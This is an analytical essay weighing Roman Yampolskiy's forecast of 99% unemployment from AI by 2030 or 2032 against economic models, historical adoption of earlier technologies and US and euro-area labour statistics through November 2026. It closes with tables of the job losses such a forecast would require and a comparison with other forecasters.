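The two models' apparent disagreement about wages comes mostly from their different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks and have raised wages well above what people could earn without them. In their model, too, wages after the collapse equal those in an economy with no automation. Restrepo's result is therefore consistent with the possibility that workers could be much poorer than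 they are today.

Restrepo describes two ways the transition to AGI could happen. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over gradually and total wages keep rising. If computing power is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, some wages drop suddenly each time AI learns a new task. Yampolskiy's $20 employee belongs to the second case, but computing power still appears scarce on Restrepo's own figures. He puts the peak capacity of the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so the computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023 and is now too low, and AI may need far less computing power than a brain for the same job. Even so, there might not be enough for billions of AI workers soon after AGI arrives.

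Neither model predicts any unemployment, because both assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants work has it. They are relevant to Yampolskiy's forecast because wages might fall below the legal minimum or what people will accept, and then people would stop working.

The number of people who would lose their jobs also depends on how the remaining work is divided. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, reports the argument that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. The arithmetic is right, since 60% of workers on five days do as much work as all of them on three. By the same arithmetic, 99% unemployment is equivalent to everyone working 24 minutes a week. Official statistics would then count everyone as employed, but the real difference is that everyone would be paid, instead of only 1% of workers.

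### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones draws on the history of innovation to argue that bottlenecks, steps that AI can't speed up and that limit everything else, will keep it from taking every job. A model by Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording, discussed on the podcast Justified Posteriors, divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical one. In the model, output and wages level off however much AI improves, because more thinking doesn't move more goods. This is a strong argument against mass unemployment from software alone. Yampolskiy would reply that robots remove the physical bottleneck, so the answer again depends on how good and how numerous the robots become.

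Employers can also be slow to use a machine that already works, and economists often cite the telephone company AT&T as an example. In an account for 80,000 Hours, Webb dates the automatic telephone switch to 1892 and says the number of operators in the United States peaked in 1920, when AT&T was the country's largest employer. The peak may have come later, since operators made up about 1.9% of employed women in 1920 and 2.1% in 1930. The last manual operator's job disappeared around 1980.

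AT&T had a practical reason to wait. New equipment was expensive even for a village exchange, where it might replace one operator rather than the many it replaced in a city. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, add that AT&T had built its whole business around the operators, who had once been more than half of its workforce. It began to automate only in the late 1910s, which they put at more than 30 years after the invention.

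In any one city, however, the change was abrupt. Once the exchange switched over, the number of young women who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80%. *Answering the Call of Automation* finds that later groups of young women were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. But the women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work ten years later. Most economists would expect AI to have a similar effect, with harm to some workers and little change in total employment. The comparison fails if AI can also do the clerical and service jobs.

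Electricity and computers also spread slowly, each taking about 30 years to reach half of its eventual use, according to Webb. If Yampolskiy's forecast is about actual job losses by 2030, employers would have three years after AGI to replace almost everyone. AI would have to spread ten times as fast as electricity to reach even half of its eventual use in that time.

AI might spread faster than earlier technologies in office work, because companies already have the computers and internet connections, and a drop-in AI employee would not need new equipment in every town. Korinek also expects faster change. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), he says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while "AI may give us only a few years." Employers wouldn't need mass layoffs, either. Webb gives the example of a McDonald's that could automate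 everything. If half of its workers leave within six months, it would only have to stop hiring, and it would have almost no staff within about a year.

Other obstacles would remain. Webb expects doctors' and lawyers' associations to delay AI in their professions for a long time by insisting on a human in charge. Robots, like the telephone exchanges, require somebody to pay for equipment at every site. The case for fast adoption is therefore good for unregulated desk work but poor for most other jobs.

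The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is not an economist but studies how new technologies spread. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He distinguishes inventing a technology from turning it into products and getting people to use them. But he accepts that AI is as important as the industrial revolution and that future jobs will be radically different.

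Narayanan's argument counts heavily against a sudden collapse in employment when AGI arrives, but much less against a gradual loss of work over 20 years, which Yampolskiy also thinks possible. Narayanan accepts that his general framework might stop working if AI began to improve itself rapidly, and some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. But even then, employers would have to buy the new systems and, in many jobs, regulators would have to allow them.

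### How large the market for human service could be

Yampolskiy's one exception is work that customers want a person to do. In *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), published by the think tank EIG, its chief economist Adam Ozimek takes this market much more seriously than Yampolskiy does and objects to the general pessimism about AI and work.

The market for services that people want from other people could grow a great deal once everything else is cheap. Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year, $5,000 of it on these services and $45,000 on things machines can make. If the machine-made things become 90% cheaper, the household can buy the same ones for $4,500 and save $40,500. If it spends half of the savings on services from people, its spending on them rises from $5,000 to $25,250. At unchanged wages, that would pay for about five times as many hours of human work.

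The size of the market today makes little difference. By the same calculation, a household that started out spending only $500 on human service would end up spending $22,775 on it. So even if Yampolskiy is right that such demand is a tiny part of the present economy, it doesn't follow that only 1% of jobs would survive. The number that survived would depend on how people spent the money they saved, which nobody knows.

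People who want human service would also need the money to pay for it. The example assumes that the household still has $50,000, but most households live on wages. If wages disappear, the demand for human service has to come from the owners of AI and robots, or from people who receive part of the owners' income through taxes and benefits.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is very strong. He imagines an AI that is as good as the world's best therapists, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and he asks who would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". These are good examples for services where the customer wants a result, but they have little bearing on a live concert or a football match, where the audience wants to watch people.

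Korinek and Suh consider jobs that society might reserve for humans, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages rising even if machines could do everything. But they doubt that all such jobs would last. If AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones, leaving cases to humans would be hard to defend.

### Fear of AI and the call to prepare

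Forecasts like Yampolskiy's may themselves reduce employment. Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, argued in The New York Times that fear of AI could lower employment (Fox Business, *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*). People who expect to lose their jobs may put off buying a car or a house, and firms that expect weak sales may stop hiring. Shiller cited a poll in which 70% of respondents believed AI would reduce the number of jobs, and he asked Silicon Valley's leaders to stop promoting such stories.

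Fear could plausibly deepen a recession, but it could not produce anything like 99% unemployment. The risk of frightening people is a reason to be careful with numbers and dates, but it is not evidence that a forecast is false.

Many economists have decided that a warning is worth the risk. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Korinek was one of the statement's four organisers and was then on leave at Anthropic. Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

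The statement's signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, in much less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, points out that the signatories include Daron Acemoglu, the most rigorous skeptic among economists of claims about AI and productivity. Acemoglu had said that recent advances made him more worried about near-term disruption. The statement gives no unemployment rate and no date for job losses. The signatories also ask governments and companies to steer AI towards helping workers, which assumes that people will still be working.

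## The labour market so far and the pace the forecast requires

By November 2026, 14 months after Yampolskiy made his forecast, AI had not visibly reduced total employment in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases the official figures on a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The table compares the month of the forecast with the latest month. The earlier figures come from the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2025), and the later ones from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's data.

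| Measure | September 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rate | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Share of adults who work or are looking for work | 62.4% | 61.8% |

Unemployment fell although a slightly smaller share of adults had jobs, because fewer people were looking for one. The same thing happened in November alone. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate still dropped by a tenth of a point because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. A one-month change of that size could easily be chance. Berger (2026) argues in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the labour force probably isn't shrinking yet.

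The number of people who want a job but aren't looking for one barely changed between September 2025 and October 2026, going from 5.9 million to 6.0 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It should have grown if AI were driving people to give up on finding work. The number who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them fell from 557,000 to 448,000. These comparisons are rough because the Bureau updates its population estimates every January, but they show no sign of a hidden rise in unemployment.

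Jobs have not disappeared from the part of the economy where Yampolskiy expects the losses to begin, either. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, gained 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. The much smaller information sector lost 33,000 from August to October.

Unemployment in the euro area rose slightly, from 6.3% to 6.6%, in the year to October 2026, according to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026). About half a million more people were out of work. Eurostat and the American statistics both count people as unemployed only if they have looked for a job in the last four weeks, so the figures are broadly comparable.

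### Effects on particular groups

Total employment can hold steady while some groups do badly. A study by researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution, published a month after Yampolskiy's forecast, looked for broad disruption in government data on job losses, length of unemployment and changes in the mix of occupations. The mix had shifted slightly since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but no more than in earlier periods (Roytburg, 2025, *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*). The study's lead author, Martha Gimbel, thought a slowing economy, an ageing population and lower immigration mattered more than AI.

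Gimbel's co-author Molly Kinder said the method could detect a house fire but couldn't "pick up a stove fire in the kitchen". Translators or customer service workers might be losing their jobs without affecting the totals. She expected larger losses when companies rebuilt their operations around AI, not when individual workers started using chatbots. The study also predates the much more capable models of 2026, so it is mainly useful as a starting point.

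A newer analysis from July 2026 by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economic research, looks more closely at AI. It compares workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few such tasks. The comparison builds on a measure from *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which combines what AI could do in theory with what people use it for. If AI were replacing people, unemployment should have risen faster in the first group, but Lichtenberg reports that it had not.

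McCrory's employer has an interest in reassuring the public about AI, but his result contradicts warnings from its chief executive. A more serious problem is that government statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in these statistics, so a comparison between occupations could miss the people AI might hurt first. The Bureau does count unemployed people looking for their first job, and their number fell slightly, from 813,000 in September 2025 to 778,000 in October 2026.

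#### Young workers

The best evidence that AI is reducing employment for some workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations, after adjusting for events that affected whole firms. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

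The gap was about 19% in the study's August 2026 revision, according to Quasa's *AI's 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026). This figure compares young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the more exposed ones had fallen by about 11%. The revised study found no widespread job losses across the economy and did not claim that AI had caused the gap.

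Even a gap of that size has little effect on total employment. If five million people aged 22 to 25 work in highly exposed occupations, there would be about 6.2 million without the gap. The missing 1.2 million jobs would be 0.7% of American employment, and some of the people who would have held them have found other work.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same effect in the government's household survey. They compared June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, with the previous four summers. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that recent graduates might face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu found no such spike, and recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without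 degrees.

Fairlie and Wu then counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed. This made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but the rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do from home, which would be weak support for Yampolskiy's prediction that computer work will be automated first.

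The two studies are compatible. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager adds to the gap in the payroll study but does not count as unemployed. The household survey also includes few recent graduates, so a modest rise in their unemployment could go unnoticed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts the unemployment rate for new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

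AI is not the only possible reason. *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports McCrory's point that since 2022 the American job market has cooled more than ever before outside a recession. Employers have hired and fired few people, which is hardest on those who don't yet have a job.

#### Programmers and customer service workers

Software development is the occupation where AI has advanced furthest, and demand for programmers is recovering. McCrory says postings for software jobs have been rising since May 2025, faster than the average for other jobs. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 15% increase in American software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles, but a 20% fall in employment among young developers. So far, companies seem to be using AI in place of beginners while still competing for experienced programmers.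 If AI could already do the whole job, companies would have no reason to advertise for senior staff, though replacing beginners could be an early stage of replacing everyone.

The first version of the payroll study, from August 2025, found steep relative declines in entry-level jobs in both customer service and software development, Roytburg reports. Daron Acemoglu thinks there is little evidence outside coding that AI affects highly skilled workers, but he does expect it to displace customer service workers, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

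Lichtenberg reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slower job growth through 2034 for customer support representatives, technical writers and data entry workers. Yampolskiy's forecast would require nearly all of these jobs to disappear by 2030 or 2032.

Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects on employment may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. That would fit the evidence on young workers. It also means that a low unemployment rate isn't enough to show that AI has had no effect.

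### The pace required

The American labour force in November 2026 was about 170.5 million people, of whom 163.6 million had jobs. At 99% unemployment, only 1.7 million would, a loss of about 162 million jobs. To reach that level by December 2030, 49 months later, the economy would have to lose a net average of about 3.3 million jobs a month. Over the 12 months before October 2026, employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month.

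American employers cut just over 20 million jobs in April 2020, the worst month on record, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Yampolskiy's forecast would require losses on that scale about every six months for four years. Many of the workers who lost their jobs in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and soon went back, whereas he expects nobody to go back.

If the deadline is the end of 2032, the United States would have to lose 2.2 million jobs a month for 73 months, which is equivalent to repeating the job losses of April 2020 about every nine months. Yampolskiy did not limit the forecast to the United States. To meet the 2030 deadline, the world, with roughly 3.5 billion workers, would have to lose about 70 million jobs a month.

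Job losses would probably be uneven over time, since employers might do little until AGI arrives and then act quickly. But every month without large losses raises the pace required in the months that remain. If the losses began in January 2028, the economy would have to lose 4.5 million jobs a month to reach 99% unemployment by the end of 2030.

### Measuring 99% unemployment

The official unemployment rate could be far below 99% even if almost all work had disappeared, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job, as most people eventually would if there were none to apply for.

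However, the unemployment rate would fall far only if nearly everyone without a job stopped looking for work. Suppose 1.7 million Americans still have jobs and the other 168.8 million members of today's labour force don't. If nine in ten of those without jobs stop looking, the unemployment rate is still 91%. For it to fall to 10%, all but about one in 900 would have to stop looking.

A country could plausibly report 10% unemployment with hardly anyone at work, because only people who are looking for work count as unemployed. People often keep looking because they need money or because a benefit requires it. If governments paid everyone an income without asking them to look for work, people would have little reason to send out applications that no employer wanted.

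The employment-to-population ratio avoids this problem. If the forecast came true, it would fall from 59.3% to about 0.6%. Yampolskiy's 99% is best read as "nearly all", so missing it by a few points shouldn't count against him. If the ratio fell below about 6%, he would have been right about nearly everything important, because nine in ten of today's jobs would be gone.

The ratio has a weakness too, because it falls as the population ages, even when jobs are plentiful. The same ratio for people aged 25 to 54 is more useful for spotting early signs of trouble, because few of them are retired or studying. Berger puts it at 80.7% in November 2026, and McCrory says it was near its highest level in decades that summer.

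The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts anyone who did any paid work in the survey week as employed, even a former accountant who babysat for an hour. Job losses hidden in this way would show up as a fall in total hours worked, but the Bureau's index of hours worked in private companies rose by 1.3% in the year to October 2026.

None of these measures can test the weaker version of the forecast, that machines *could* do 99% of jobs by 2030, whether or not employers use them. If Yampolskiy meant only this, full employment in December 2030 would not prove him wrong. A better test would be whether a customer could buy an AI accountant or a robot plumber that did the whole job without help.

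### What should be visible by 2027 and 2028

The table gives the employment-to-population ratio at the end of each year on three paths, assuming that the adult population stays the same. On two of them, the economy loses a fixed number of jobs every month. The third more closely follows the order in which Yampolskiy expects jobs to be automated. It assumes that a third of jobs are office jobs, that AI takes them over during 2028 and 2029, and that robots take over all the manual jobs in 2030.

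| End of | Steady losses to 2030 | Steady losses to 2032 | Office jobs first, manual jobs in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 44% | 49% | 59% |
| 2028 | 29% | 39% | 49% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 2030 | 0.6% | 20% | 0.6% |

Total employment at the end of 2027 will therefore be weak evidence about the forecast, because it could still be normal if AGI has only just arrived. If the forecast is right, though, unemployment among experienced workers in the most exposed occupations should by then be rising faster than among other workers, and demand for senior programmers should have collapsed. McCrory has said that such a rise in unemployment would change his mind, and that his judgement holds for only 12 months, until about July 2027. If both groups are still doing as well as everyone else at the end of 2027, either AGI is late or employers are slow to use it.

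The end of 2028 is a much better test. Even on the path where office jobs go first, fewer than half of adults would have work by then. If more than 55% still had work, about 150 million jobs would have to disappear in two years, or more than six million a month. That would effectively rule out 2030. It would not rule out 2032, but that date would still require the loss of about three million jobs a month and enough robots by then to take over manual work on a huge scale.

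A fall in the ratio would not by itself show that Yampolskiy was right, because an ordinary recession also destroys jobs. After a recession, employers start hiring again when sales recover. His argument implies that output would keep growing while employment fell, and that the people who lost their jobs would not find new ones.

### Other forecasts

Other forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ in what they measure as well as in their numbers.

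| Forecaster | Date | Horizon | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kai-Fu Lee | January 2019 | About 2034 | AI displaces about 40% of the world's jobs |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | One to five years | Unemployment of 10–20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | September 2025 | 2030 or 2032 | 99% unemployment |
| Panel of US economists | May 2026 | Ten years | Mostly uncertain whether unemployment will rise substantially |
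| Peter McCrory | July 2026 | One year | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI |

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to compare with Yampolskiy's, because it gives an unemployment rate and ends at about the same time. For US unemployment to reach 20% by May 2030, the economy would have to lose about 27 million jobs, or 650,000 a month from November 2026. Even that severe pace is only a fifth of what Yampolskiy's forecast requires. The early end of Amodei's range was May 2026, a year after he spoke, and unemployment that month was 4.3%.

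Amodei has also changed his emphasis several times. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 Amodei said people whose jobs were 90% automated might do much more of the remaining 10%. A month later he was again warning that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now, according to Fairlie and Wu.

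Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, gave his figure on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. It refers to jobs displaced, so it could come true with low unemployment if the workers found other jobs. The economist Nouriel Roubini's figure of 80% is closer to Yampolskiy's, but it is for 2050, 20 years later. Tao Lin, the Anthropic researcher, goes as far as Yampolskiy in predicting that almost everyone will become unemployable. That is a stronger claim than predicting high unemployment, because people who are unemployable have no prospect of going back to work.

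Economists are much less certain. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of them whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. According to Chicago Booth Review, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, with answers weighted by the economists' confidence. But more than half expected AI to reduce the earning potential of many highly skilled workers.

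The panel's uncertainty is consistent with serious job losses. But a "substantial increase" in unemployment could mean a rise from 4% to 8%, so even if every economist had agreed, that would have been little support for a forecast of 99%.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), based on a technical report by Korinek and colleagues, presents scenarios that connect unemployment to economic growth. In these scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth. Serious harm appears only in those where the economy grows faster than it ever has. Yampolskiy's forecast belongs with these faster-growth scenarios because it would need AI and robots to take over nearly all of the world's work within a few years.
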